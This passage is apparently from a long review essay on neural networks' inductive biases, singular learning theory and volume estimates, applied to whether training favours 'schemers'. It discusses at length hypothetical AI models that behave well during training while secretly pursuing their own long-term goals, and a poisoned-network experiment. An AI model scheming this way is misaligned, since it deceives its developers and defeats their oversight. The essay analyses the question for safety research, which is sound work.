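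Chiang and colleagues have since proposed a related idea, the "volume hypothesis", that among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more volume than those that don't. If so, SGD would find good solutions mainly because there are so many of them. They tested this by drawing random weights until a network fitted a small training set, and reported that the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that the hypothesis doesn't require any single region of good weights to be large, since there could be many small ones.

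Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, argue that the trained networks in that comparison were at a disadvantage. Chiang and colleagues drew each starting weight from between −1 and 1, which is large for this purpose. A network with large weights gives very confident answers, so once they are right, the measured error is close to zero and SGD almost stops. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks on just 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large starting weights, SGD scored 83.6% on test images and random sampling scored 82.8%. With standard starting weights, SGD's score rose to 96.3%, while random sampling's stayed about the same. When they started SGD from a random network that already fitted the data, it nearly always moved to a better one.

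Peleg and Hein also varied network size. Widening the networks improved results with SGD but not with random sampling, so they attribute that benefit to SGD. Adding layers worsened results with random sampling, and either worsened them or made no difference with SGD, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture.

Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that random sampling in matrix factorisation generalises worse as the model gets wider and better as it gets deeper. Matrix factorisation is a simplified problem that theorists often use in place of a full network. Peleg and Hein saw the opposite result for depth, so depth's effect seems to vary with the problem.

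The amount of training data may explain part of the conflict. Random sampling is so slow that Peleg and Hein could use at most 32 training examples, whereas a study by Yang and colleagues that supported the volume hypothesis used much larger training sets. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) looked at the range in between, with 30, 300 and 600 examples. They restricted every weight to +1 or −1, so the number of possible settings is finite, but even their smallest network had about 76,000 weights and therefore about 2^76,000 settings.

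To estimate how many of these settings generalise well, they used the Wang-Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics. It moves through the settings by flipping a few weights at a time. Each time it reaches a combination of training and test accuracy, it adds a penalty that makes it less likely to return to that combination. Combinations shared by more settings need larger penalties before the algorithm visits every combination equally often, so the final penalties can be used to estimate how many settings belong to each one.

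SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew, across three network designs and two image datasets. This fits the earlier findings, since Mingard and colleagues saw close agreement between the two methods with 10,000 training images and Peleg and Hein saw a large gap with 16.

If the trend continues to large models, the comparison of volumes that Turner asked for would be a reasonable guide to what SGD selects. That is a long extrapolation, because these experiments used small networks and tasks with a correct answer for every example. They did not include the stage in which a language model carries out long tasks for reward, which causes most of the worry about schemers.

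### Slowly varying functions

So far, "simple" has mostly meant "has a short description". The bias can also be described in terms of frequency. Any reasonably well-behaved function can be broken down into waves, much as a sound can be broken down into pitches. A function dominated by low frequencies changes slowly as its input changes, while one dominated by high frequencies can jump back and forth between very similar inputs. Ordinary networks tend towards low frequencies, and they tend to learn those first. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a 2019 finding by Nakkiran and colleagues that networks trained by SGD start with something close to a straight-line rule and then learn increasingly complex functions.

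Low frequency and short description length often go together, but they are different properties. A rule that alternates between 0 and 1 a thousand times is easy to describe but has a very high frequency.

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) build on earlier work that traced this preference to ReLU activations. If the activation function produces the bias, a different one might suit some tasks better, so the researchers let an algorithm design activation functions from scratch. It represented each one as a chain of straight segments joining about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted the points to improve the network's accuracy on data it had not trained on.

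Complexity here is the sum of all the changes in the network's output along a straight line from one training example to another. A function that rises steadily gets a lower total than one that goes up and down repeatedly.

The new activation functions brought almost no improvement in image classification. When the search started from ReLU, it ended at a smooth version that closely resembled GeLU, another widely used activation function. Teney and colleagues conclude that the usual bias is close to the best possible for such tasks.

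The results were different when the network had to output the digit in an image as a number instead of choosing one of ten classes. On the same images, the new activation functions now clearly improved accuracy, and the networks that used them learned more complex functions. The same was true of tables of data, where a small change, such as a different day of the week, can greatly change the answer. On 16 such datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and the new activation functions closed the gap.

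These experiments show that a bias towards simplicity is partly a design choice and can suit a task poorly. They also show that a network's bias involves more than complexity. On a set of house-number photographs, networks with different activation functions reached different accuracies even when their measured complexity was the same. Knowing how strongly a network is biased towards simple functions would therefore not be enough to predict which of two equally simple functions it learns.

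### Transformers

Current language models are transformers, which are more elaborate than most of the networks above, and the evidence suggests that their bias towards simple functions is, if anything, stronger. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews experiments in which transformers preferred simple functions more strongly than LSTMs, an older kind of network for text, and learned simple functions first. In one study of how well transformers handle longer inputs than they trained on, they learned the shortest program that fitted the data, as written in RASP, a small programming language designed to describe what transformers compute. The bias can also hinder learning, and according to *Sometimes less is more*, other researchers used it to construct datasets on which transformers fail to learn from noisy examples.

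Much of this work measures simplicity by sensitivity. A function's sensitivity at a given input is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) uses three functions of an N-bit string to show why average sensitivity can be misleading.

| Function | What it outputs | Average sensitivity | Inputs where no single flip matters | Can transformers learn it for long inputs? |
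|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | Whether the number of 1s is even | N | None | No |
| FIRST | The first bit | 1 | None | No |
| MAJORITY | Whether there are more 1s than 0s | Grows with the square root of N | Nearly all | Yes, in experiments |

Flipping any bit changes the output of PARITY, so its sensitivity is as high as possible, and researchers had long known that transformers struggle to learn it. Kövér and colleagues prove that for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function that has many inputs where no single flip matters. PARITY has no such inputs. Neither does FIRST, despite its very low average sensitivity, because flipping the first bit always changes its output. Any weight settings that compute these functions therefore take up zero volume, so random weights will practically never land on them. In the researchers' experiments, the preference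 for low sensitivity persisted after training.

The theorem concerns an idealised transformer that must answer with a fixed minimum confidence on inputs of any length. It does not rule out a transformer learning FIRST on short strings.

"Output the first bit" is about as short as a rule can be, and it is among the simplest functions by Kolmogorov complexity. The 2018 bound is consistent with a high probability for it, but that is only an upper bound, and on long inputs the actual probability is zero. So we can't assume that a network will favour a rule just because it is short in English or in a programming language.

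### Does simplicity explain generalisation or rename it?

The usual conclusion from this research is that networks obey Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation of the evidence. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues that calling this Occam's razor makes the account sound more complete than it is.

They compare it with an older explanation from statistical learning theory, which assigns a capacity to a whole class of models. Capacity is roughly how flexibly the class can fit any data. If the capacity is small and there is enough data, every model in the class will provably do about as well on new data as it did in training. This guarantee doesn't require any single model to be simple, so it holds even for a small class made up entirely of complicated models.

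The theorem gives no useful guarantee for large neural networks, because their capacity is too large. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues randomly labelled the images in a standard dataset and found that networks could still learn nearly all of the labels, which requires a large capacity. Yet the same networks generalise well when the labels are correct.

The newer explanations therefore refer to the simplicity of the individual function that training selects. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links this kind of simplicity to good generalisation in the way the older theory does for capacity. They also object that it has no fixed meaning. The length of a description depends on the language, and for any function one can design a language that makes its description short or long. In their view, calling a property of functions "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data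 look like a familiar rule of good method.

The paper by Valle Pérez and colleagues contains a theorem that might seem to fill the gap. Suppose a learner samples from the functions that fit m training examples in proportion to their prior probability. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its expected error ε on new data satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

where P(S) is again the probability that random weights fit the data. Take 10,000 examples with two possible labels, and set δ at 0.05. If random weights fit all the examples with probability 2^(−1,000), the expected error is at most about 7%. If every function is equally probable, random weights fit them with probability 2^(−10,000), and the limit is 50%, which is no better than guessing.

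A network generalises well if its prior gives the training data a high enough probability, which depends on the data as much as on the network. Sterkenburg and colleagues make this point about similar theorems, which give useful guarantees only if the prior happens to favour the functions that fit the data. The theorem does not explain why this should be true of real data.

They consider three ways to supply the missing part. The first is to assume that the world is simple, which they find hard to accept as a general claim. The second is to point out that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns for a network to find. The third is to look for explanations that hold only in particular fields, such as the statistical regularities that photographs share. The third best fits the findings of Teney and colleagues, since the usual bias suited image classification but not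 tabular data. However, adopting it means giving up on a single principle for all learning.

I would not conclude from this that "simplicity" is only a name.

 

The 2025 experiment by Mingard and colleagues counts against that reading. They measured the bias before training, then weakened it while keeping the data and the architecture the same, and the networks generalised worse on simple targets. If the bias were only a label, measuring it could not have predicted this result. But the stronger bias helped little on very complex targets, and Mingard and colleagues say that deep learning's success depends on structured data as well as on the bias.

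The objection about language is harder to answer for an AI system's goals. For a network with seven inputs, researchers can sample the functions and check which measure of complexity correlates with their probabilities. Nobody has done this for goals, and the case of FIRST shows that the functions a network favours can differ greatly from those that look simple to us. Anyone arguing that schemers are simple or complex needs a measure of simplicity that matches what training favours.

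## What makes a solution simple for a neural network?

Singular learning theory measures simplicity by how many of a network's weight settings come close to a solution, so the measure doesn't depend on a programming language or on what looks simple to people. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it as a theory of Bayesian learning, in which a learner starts with a prior over weights and updates it on the data.

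### Why counting weights fails

Statisticians have traditionally measured a model's complexity by counting its adjustable parameters. A straight line has two, a slope and a height, and a cubic curve has four. This works when every setting of the parameters gives a different function, because the data then have to determine all of them. Statisticians call such models regular.

Neural networks are not regular. Suppose a layer has four neurons but fitting the data takes only three. If the fourth neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the network's output. The network still has the same number of weights, but the data determine fewer of them.

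We also can't use the total number of weights to predict which of two solutions a network will learn, because a network has the same number of weights whether it becomes an honest model or a schemer.

### The area of near-optimal weights

Two very small models show what singular learning theory measures instead. Each has two weights, w1 and w2, that can range from −1 to 1. The correct output is always 0, and the inputs x have an average of 0 and an average square of 1.

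One model outputs w1 + w2x, and its average squared error, or loss, is w1² + w2². The other outputs w1w2x, and its loss is w1²w2². Both have zero loss when the weights are zero. We want to know how much of the square of possible weights gives each model a loss of at most 0.000001.

For w1² + w2², the near-optimal weights form a disc with a radius of 0.001. Its area is π × 0.001², or about 0.000003.

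For w1²w2², the product of the two weights must be between −0.001 and 0.001. Either weight can be large as long as the other is small, so the near-optimal weights form a thin cross along the two axes. Its area is 4 × 0.001 × (1 + ln 1,000), or about 0.03, about ten thousand times the disc's area.

The whole square has an area of 4, so a random draw of the weights lands in the disc about once in 1.3 million tries and in the cross about once in 126. In singular learning theory, a solution is simpler when its region has a larger volume (an area when there are only two weights). The zero function is therefore simpler for the second model than for the first, although both have two weights.

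The learning coefficient, written λ, describes how fast the volume shrinks as we permit less error.

| Loss | Area with error up to 0.000001 | Area with error up to 0.00000001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1² + w2² | 0.0000031 | 0.000000031 | 1 |
| w1²w2² | 0.032 | 0.0041 | 1/2 |

When the permitted error ε falls by a factor of 100, the disc shrinks by a factor of 100 and the cross by a factor of about 8. In general, the volume is roughly proportional to

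ε^λ × (ln 1/ε)^(m − 1)

where m is a whole number called the multiplicity. It is 1 for the disc and 2 for the cross, and the extra logarithm is why the cross shrinks by a factor of 8 instead of 10. In a regular model with d weights, λ is always d/2. In a neural network it can be much smaller, and it can differ from one solution to another. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on how networks work internally, explains the practical meaning: *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) associates a large λ with solutions whose loss is more likely to change substantially when the weights change slightly.

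### How error trades against volume

Watanabe's free-energy formula combines this volume with how well a solution fits the data:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss of the best weights in some region of weight space, λ is the learning coefficient there, and log is the natural logarithm. F is the region's free energy. A Bayesian learner gives each region a probability proportional to e^(−F), so it favours the region with the lowest free energy.

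The second term comes from the volume of plausible weight settings. After n examples, a setting whose average loss is ε above the best has its probability multiplied by e^(−nε), so only settings with a loss within about 1/n of the best remain plausible. These take up a volume of roughly (1/n)^λ, whose negative logarithm is λ log n.

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, while another has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 60. With 1,000 examples, the more accurate solution gains 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 from its better fit but loses 50 × ln 1,000, or about 345, because of its larger λ, so the simpler solution is far more probable. With 100,000 examples, the gain is 1,000 and the penalty only about 576, so the more accurate solution is more probable. The two are equally probable at a little under 55,000 examples. More data therefore favours more complex solutions, provided they fit better.

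If two solutions fit the data equally well, their nL terms cancel and only λ matters at this level of approximation, so more data never helps the complex one. *Patterning* (2026), a paper on using training data to shape a network's internal structure, says that λ determines which algorithm a Bayesian learner favours among those with equal loss. The counting argument is about this case, because it assumes that honest models and schemers earn the same reward. After a million examples, a solution whose λ is lower by 1/2 would be about 1,000 times as probable as the other.

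The formula is approximate, as the two small models show. With a permitted error of one in a million, which corresponds to a million examples, it predicts that the cross is 1,000 times as large as the disc. The actual ratio is about 10,000, and the difference comes from the terms the formula leaves out. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, also cautions that this account of simplicity is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to SGD.

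### Simple versus short

In one sense, λ measures the length of a description. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) consider a sender who transmits a dataset to a receiver who has the same untrained network. The sender first specifies a region of weight space, then uses that region's predictions to encode the data. Larger regions take fewer bits to specify. Urdshals and colleagues prove that the number of bits needed to specify a good enough region grows as λ log n, where n is the number of examples, so a solution with a small λ has a short description for a receiver who has this network. The theorem assumes independent examples and a network that can match the source of the data exactly.

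This description is written in weights, though, and the shortest one doesn't have to correspond to the shortest computer program. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, gave an example that later grew into *Programs as Singularities* (2025). The example uses a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) that reads its program from a tape and may misread the symbols.

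Murfet lets the chance of misreading each symbol vary, and treats these chances as the weights of a statistical model. A program that gives the right answers corresponds to the point where every chance of misreading is zero. λ is a measure of how quickly the predictions get worse as these chances rise from zero.

If a single misreading of a bit can make the program's answer wrong, that bit adds at most 1/2 to λ. If the program still gets the right answer after *s* misreadings of the bit, the bit adds at most 1/(*s* + 2), which is 1/3 for one misreading and 1/4 for two. Between two programs of equal length that fit the data equally well, a Bayesian learner would favour the one that corrects its errors.

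A longer program could even be "simpler" than a shorter one if it is better protected against misreading. If the contributions to complexity simply add up, 100 unprotected bits could contribute as much as 50, while 140 bits with protection against one misreading would contribute at most about 47.

Murfet's example concerns noisy Turing machines, and Murfet notes that nobody knows whether neural network training also favours error correction. One possible sign that it does is that transformers have "backup heads", components that take over when others fail. Still, the example shows that we can't draw conclusions about λ from the length of a goal's description alone. A schemer's goal might have a short description but be fragile when stored in a network's weights, or have a long description but be robust.

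Other work finds a closer connection between networks and short programs, but under special conditions. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and store each weight with limited precision. Developers often use weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training. Musat proves that the smallest total weight such a network needs to compute a function is approximately K/log₂K, where K is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. The logarithm appears because a network can store information in both the positions and the values of its non-zero weights. A function that needs a program of about a million bits would need roughly 50,000 non-zero weights of the smallest size.

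Musat's theorem is about the best setting of the weights, whereas λ is about the volume around a solution. Musat's preliminary work suggests that common priors over weights do not reproduce the preference for short programs when we consider all settings instead of only the best one. Training would also have to reach the best setting, which the theorem does not guarantee.

### From weights to programs

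Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, looked for a connection that covers whole volumes. The usual theorems of singular learning theory assume that new data come from the same source as the training data, which is a serious weakness when the worry is that a model will behave differently after training. His paper *From SLT to AIT* (2025) derives a limit on prediction error without this assumption.

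He started from Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers all possible programs. If a K-bit program generates the data, the method's total excess error over all its predictions is at most about K bits. Short programs are easier to learn because they can be padded with useless bits in more ways, as in the toy model of 20-bit programs.

Bushnaq replaced the programs with weight settings. Suppose one setting predicts the data well, and consider all the settings that give nearly the same probabilities as it does on every possible input. If they make up one part in 2^1,000 of weight space, a Bayesian learner's total error exceeds that of the good setting by at most 1,000 bits, plus an allowance for the differences between their probabilities. The share of weight space therefore takes the place of program length in Solomonoff induction.

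The new limit holds even when the kind of input changes, but a learner can still go wrong at that point because the limit restricts only the total error, not its timing. A learner that gives the right answer a probability of one in a million loses about 20 bits, so it could make 50 such mistakes in a row under a limit of 1,000 bits. A few mistakes might be all that matters for scheming.

Bushnaq also asks whether the share of weight space that a function occupies matches the length of its shortest program. He thinks they probably don't match for some architectures. A family of polynomials, for example, is unlikely to have the same inductive bias as a computer with limited time and memory. He expected a match for transformers that write out their reasoning step by step, since these can imitate such a computer, but he could not prove it. Even when a program is short, some values of the weights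 it doesn't need would interfere with the computation. An earlier sketch, *Proof idea SLT to AIT*, aimed for a full equivalence between the two kinds of learning. Bushnaq has since marked it as superseded and says it contains many mistakes.

Even a proof for transformers would concern Bayesian learning. It would not show that gradient descent can find a solution step by step.

### Does a small learning coefficient mean a simple function?

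Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, doubts that singular learning theory explains why networks generalise. In *My criticism of singular learning theory*, Skalse (2023) argued that nothing in the mathematics forces solutions with a small λ to be simple in any ordinary sense, because whether they are simple depends on how the model turns weights into functions.

Skalse's example is a polynomial with 15 weights. The coefficient of x⁴ is a single weight, the coefficient of x³ is a product of two weights, and so on, up to the constant term, which is a product of five. If the training data shows only that an input of 1 gives an output of 1, the model could learn the constant function 1 or the function x⁴. Skalse argued that x⁴ has the smaller λ because it lets more of the weights vary freely, so the model would be more likely to learn x⁴ even though it is the more complicated function.

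The numbers in this example don't quite support the claim, because the two functions have equal learning coefficients and x⁴ has the larger near-optimal volume only because of its higher multiplicity. But a model with a single weight w shows that Skalse's point is right. The model outputs (1 + w³)x⁴, so it computes x⁴ when w is 0 and the zero function when w is −1. Changing w by 0.1 alters the output by only 0.001x⁴ near w = 0, but by about 0.3x⁴ near w = −1. The learning coefficient λ is 1/6 for x⁴ and 1/2 for the zero function, so x⁴ is the simpler function here under the theory.

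Murfet accepted that such models exist, but replied that λ measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct setting of a particular model's weights. It was never meant to measure the complexity of a function in isolation. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more weights than data points can generalise at all, but agreed that it doesn't yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise well on real data.

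Other participants thought the polynomial was not typical. One described a ReLU network whose graph is made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the joint between them can slide along without changing the function, so simpler functions leave more weights free. Skalse agreed that λ is probably related to simplicity in neural networks, but said that this is an extra assumption about how they turn weights into functions. Skalse would therefore rather study this parameter-function map directly, as in the experiments with random weights.

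For schemers, the exchange means we can't take λ from a general theorem. Someone would have to work it out or measure it for networks that hold particular goals.

Dmitry Vaintrob raised a different problem in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. The theory describes what happens as the number of examples grows without limit while the network stays the same size. He wrote that reaching that limit may take a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of weights.

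The small models show why this matters. If we add one millionth of w1² + w2² to the loss w1²w2², the near-optimal area hardly changes at a permitted error of 0.000001 and is still about 0.03. But at a permitted error of 10^(−12), the added term cuts off the arms of the cross and leaves roughly a disc. The added term doubles λ from 1/2 to 1, but a million examples would be too few to detect the change.

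Vaintrob gives two cases in which the theory's predictions fail even for Bayesian learning. One is networks that learn modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), and the other is the approximation of a large table of weights by the product of two smaller ones. In the second case, the theory requires some quantities to be exactly zero, but in real networks they only get gradually smaller. Vaintrob still values the experiments based on the theory, because the quantities they measure are informative whether or not the theory's limit applies.

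### Measurements on real networks

Researchers estimate λ by moving the weights randomly around their trained values and measuring how much the loss rises. Urdshals and colleagues checked such estimates on Pythia, a family of open language models, using models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by a set amount. A model with a large λ should need finer rounding, since its near-optimal region is smaller. Over much of training, the number of rounding levels a model needed rose almost linearly with its estimated λ. But Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates are sensitive to the procedure's settings and probably differ from the true values.

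*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) adds that researchers making earlier estimates on models of this size had no independently identified mechanism to check them against and no reference for how far to let the weights move.

Belrose, who had wanted to measure the possible outcomes of training under the distribution of starting weights, worked on a more direct approach with Scherlis. Their paper, *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), estimates the chance that randomly drawn starting weights would land close to a given trained network. They count a network as close if it gives nearly the same output probabilities on a set of test inputs, and so does every network on the straight line between the two.

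The method starts from the trained weights and moves in a random direction until the outputs change by more than the permitted amount, then records the distance. It repeats this for 100 or more directions and combines the distances into an estimate of the volume, giving more weight to places where the starting distribution is denser.

The volume is hard to estimate because in *d* dimensions it depends on distance raised to the power *d*. The smallest network that Scherlis and Belrose tested has 4,810 weights, so a direction in which the distance is 1% longer than in another contributes about 6 × 10^20 times as much to the volume. Nearly all the volume therefore lies in a few rare directions that a random sample will miss, and Scherlis and Belrose say that the basic method's estimate is very likely too low by millions of orders of magnitude. They improve it by using information that the training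 software already keeps about which weights matter least to sample more of the long directions.

They applied the improved method to the small network that reads handwritten digits, an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, and a small language model, Pythia 31M. They estimated the chance of drawing the trained Pythia model at random as about 1 in 10^360,000,000. That is nearly 40 bits per weight, though computers usually store a weight in 32 bits or fewer. Either the estimated probability is still much too low, or training has moved the weights to values that are very improbable under the starting distribution.

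Scherlis and Belrose used the image classifier for a comparison closer to scheming. They trained an ordinary version and a "poisoned" one, which they also trained to give wrong answers on a separate set of images. The poisoned network had the smaller estimated volume, even when they measured it on ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved alike. Estimated volume can therefore help distinguish networks that behave alike on the inputs used to measure it.

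For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the ordinary network's only at around 30,000 steps, which is also when the losses on ordinary new images and on the separate set moved far apart. Its final volume was probably small because it had to store many arbitrary wrong answers. A schemer doesn't need to do that, since one long-term goal might produce all its misbehaviour, so we can't infer from this result whether schemers would also have small volumes.

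Scherlis and Belrose don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. Their method rarely overestimates by much, so they treat a larger estimate as a better one, but this doesn't show how much volume they have missed. They also ran into the limits of the computer's arithmetic when they permitted only very small changes. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* describes another weakness of such estimates. Doubling the weights in one layer and halving those in the next can leave a network's behaviour exactly the same, but its measured volume may change.

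### Why nobody can yet measure the volume of schemers

Scherlis and Belrose hope that their estimators will eventually help detect scheming in a particular model. Settling the counting argument would take much more, because it requires the comparison of total volumes that Turner asked for.

This method measures the region around one existing network. Schemers might occupy a huge number of separate regions, and we can't tell from an estimate for one how many others exist. Reordering the 40 neurons in a single layer gives about 8 × 10^47 copies of the same network, but honest networks have just as many copies, so these cancel out when we compare the two. Different ways of building a schemer would not cancel out, and nobody has a list of them.

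Pakman and colleagues' method for counting weight settings doesn't need a starting network, but it sorts settings by their accuracy on training and test data, which a computer can calculate for any network. To count schemers this way, researchers would need a score that separates them from honest models. Ordinary behaviour can't provide that score, because the two behave alike in training and researchers don't know which other inputs would reveal a schemer. For the same reason, the region around an honest network could contain schemers if none of the test inputs would lead them to act differently.

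The estimates may also be too imprecise. An error of only 0.1% in the exponent for Pythia 31M would amount to 360,000 orders of magnitude. Hubinger's example of a bias so strong that it might require a fundamentally different way of training was ten thousand bits, or about 3,000 orders of magnitude. Errors of 0.1% would hide even a bias of that size, unless the errors for schemers and honest models largely cancelled.

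## Would a bias towards simplicity favour schemers?

Nobody can measure how much of weight space schemers take up, so people who argue about their simplicity usually imagine the parts a schemer would need and compare their lengths. Hubinger concludes from such a comparison that a bias towards simplicity favours schemers. In the *Simplicity arguments* section of his 2023 report, Carlsmith agrees that schemers probably can have simpler goals but thinks the advantage may be very small. Belrose and Pope think the biases of real networks count against schemers.

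### Hubinger's comparison

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger divides a trained model into a world model, an optimiser that searches for ways to achieve a goal, and the goal itself. The complexity of the whole is then

world model + optimiser + goal

Any model that succeeds at hard and varied tasks has to understand the world and plan well, so Hubinger treats the first two parts as equal in every candidate and compares only the goals.

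He illustrates the candidates with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, about people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he wants the same things as God. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever it tells him. Blaise Pascal would rather study mathematics, but follows it to stay out of hell.

A model like Jesus has a goal that spells out the developers' aims in full. A model like Luther has a goal that only refers to those aims, such as "do what these people want". This goal is shorter, but it has to refer to the right thing. If it means doing whatever Bob, the head of the company, says, the model will lose reward whenever Bob's words differ from what training rewards. A model like Pascal is a schemer, and its goal can be the simplest possible long-term goal, perhaps making paperclips.

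As the developers' aims become more complicated, the goals of the Jesus and Luther models take longer to describe, while the description of the goal of the Pascal model, the schemer, stays the same length. Hubinger infers that a schemer will be the simplest candidate once the aims are complicated enough.

The case that simplicity favours schemers is weaker if a model can earn full reward with a simple goal that doesn't involve scheming. Hubinger and others have suggested that "minimise the error in predicting the next word" is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals, which is one reason Hubinger worries less about pretraining. Carlsmith doesn't see why that goal should be much simpler than "get reward on this episode". If it isn't, a model that seeks reward could compete with schemers on simplicity even if the developers' aims are complicated. In his talk, Hubinger argued that reward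 is harder to specify than it sounds, since it could mean the output of a mathematical function or the contents of certain transistors.

### Does a schemer need anything else?

Someone at the talk objected that a schemer must be more complex than an honest model, because it needs its own goal and an understanding of training. Hubinger replied that a schemer needs more computation but not a longer description. A planner with a long-term goal can work out afresh each time that good behaviour serves that goal. The conclusion then appears only in the temporary values the network computes as it runs, and takes up no space in the weights.

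This reply works best for a model that has a general planner and stores its goal separately. Carlsmith points out that a real network may be messier. Reasoning about why reward is useful and when to stop behaving well might then need its own weights, on top of the extra reasoning that Carlsmith separately counts against schemers. A commenter on the talk also doubted that lengthening a goal's time horizon is always easy. A habit such as wrapping up near the end of a task has no obvious long-term version.

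The same commenter raised a more serious problem. To scheme, a model needs a world model that contains the training objective and some way of referring to it. An honest model could use the same reference to specify its own goal, which might then be at least as simple as the schemer's.

Hubinger could answer that a schemer doesn't need to store the reference, because it can use everything else it knows to infer what training rewards. An honest model of Luther's kind can make inferences too, but it needs a correct starting point. If its goal picks out the wrong person's wishes, learning more about the developers won't correct that goal. A schemer has a reason to correct such a mistake, since the mistake would reduce its reward. So the comparison depends on how much complexity it takes to pick out the right thing to care about in a world model that already contains it.

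### Carlsmith's estimates

Hubinger measures simplicity by program length, which depends on the programming language, and Carlsmith isn't sure that the difference between languages is small enough to ignore here. A similar disagreement came up in the comments on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*. One commenter imagined filling an ideal agent's goal slot with random bits, favouring short strings, and would have bet 999,999 to 1 against getting one particular eccentric goal. The author replied that there is probably no single correct way to encode goals as bits, so the odds are undefined.

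Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters, or weights, that a network uses to carry out an algorithm. He first estimates how many it needs to represent a concept such as honesty. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and uses at most 1% of them, or 10 billion, to represent at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters. If a schemer's goal took a single parameter, leaving honesty out of the goal would save at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the model.

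Even that overstates the schemer's advantage, because a schemer has to understand honesty anyway. The comparison should count only the extra complexity of turning a known concept into a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but it isn't obvious that someone who has learned both concepts needs any more machinery to pursue wabi-sabi than pleasure.

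To put a limit on the difference, Carlsmith imagines that the model keeps its concepts in a numbered database and that its goal is to pursue the concept at a particular address. Concepts with low numbers have shorter addresses. If the developers' aim is number 12,634 and reward is number 35,364, any schemer's goal among the first 100 would be simpler to point to than either.

Suppose the database has 2^50 concepts, about a million billion. Fifty bits are enough to give each one a different address, so an efficient system needs no more than 50 bits per address on average. If the simplest non-schemer's goal has an address of average length, and each bit takes one parameter, then pointing to that goal takes at most 50 more parameters than pointing to the simplest schemer's goal. That is one in every 20 billion of the model's parameters. Carlsmith presents this as an aid to intuition and expects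 the details to be tricky.

### Negligible, or a million billion to one?

Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on why simplicity matters. Carlsmith finds it most plausible that simplicity matters because it frees up parameters that can be used to get more reward. In that case, the relevant figure is the share of the model's capacity that is freed, and 50 extra parameters out of a trillion could hardly increase reward noticeably.

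If SGD instead favours simplicity for its own sake, and the prior probability halves with every extra bit, a 50-bit difference gives odds of 2^50 to 1, or about 10^15 to 1. Carlsmith doesn't make this conversion, and says he hasn't looked deeply into the evidence for such a bias.

| What the non-schemer's goal costs | Extra bits | Share of a trillion parameters | Odds for the schemer if each bit halves the prior |
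|---|---|---|---|
| Storing a whole concept | 999,999 | 1 in a million | About 10^301,030 to 1 |
| Pointing to one of 2^50 concepts | 50 | 1 in 20 billion | About 10^15 to 1 |
| Pointing to one of 2^20 concepts | 20 | 1 in 50 billion | About a million to 1 |
| Pointing to a concept with a short address | 10 | 1 in 100 billion | About 1,000 to 1 |

The halving rule has some experimental support. Mingard and colleagues found that, in a small network with narrow starting weights, the probability of a function fell by roughly half with each unit of complexity. But they measured whole functions of seven inputs, and nobody knows whether the rule applies to the choice of a goal inside a language model.

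The odds of 2^50 to 1 in Carlsmith's example also come directly from his assumption that there are 2^50 concepts. He says that the precise number of concepts doesn't matter much, which is true for the share of capacity, but with 2^20 concepts the odds fall from about a million billion to one to about a million to one.

This simplicity argument restates the counting argument. Steven Byrnes has described counting and simplicity as two sides of the same coin. In his example, "the goal is" is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness", but if the random bits that come next set the model's goal, it will nearly always be something other than helpfulness. If all 2^50 addresses for goals were equally long, no individual schemer would be simpler than the honest model, but schemers could still be favoured as a group by almost 2^50 to 1 because there would be so many of them. Carlsmith warns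 against concluding that any one schemer has a simple algorithm because schemers are likely as a group.

An honest goal's address may also be shorter than average, because an efficient system gives short addresses to concepts that come up often. If the developers' aim accounted for one in every 1,000 uses of concepts, its address would need only about 10 bits, and the simplest schemer's advantage would be at most about 1,000 to 1. Hubinger thinks a modest change to training might overcome a bias of that size.

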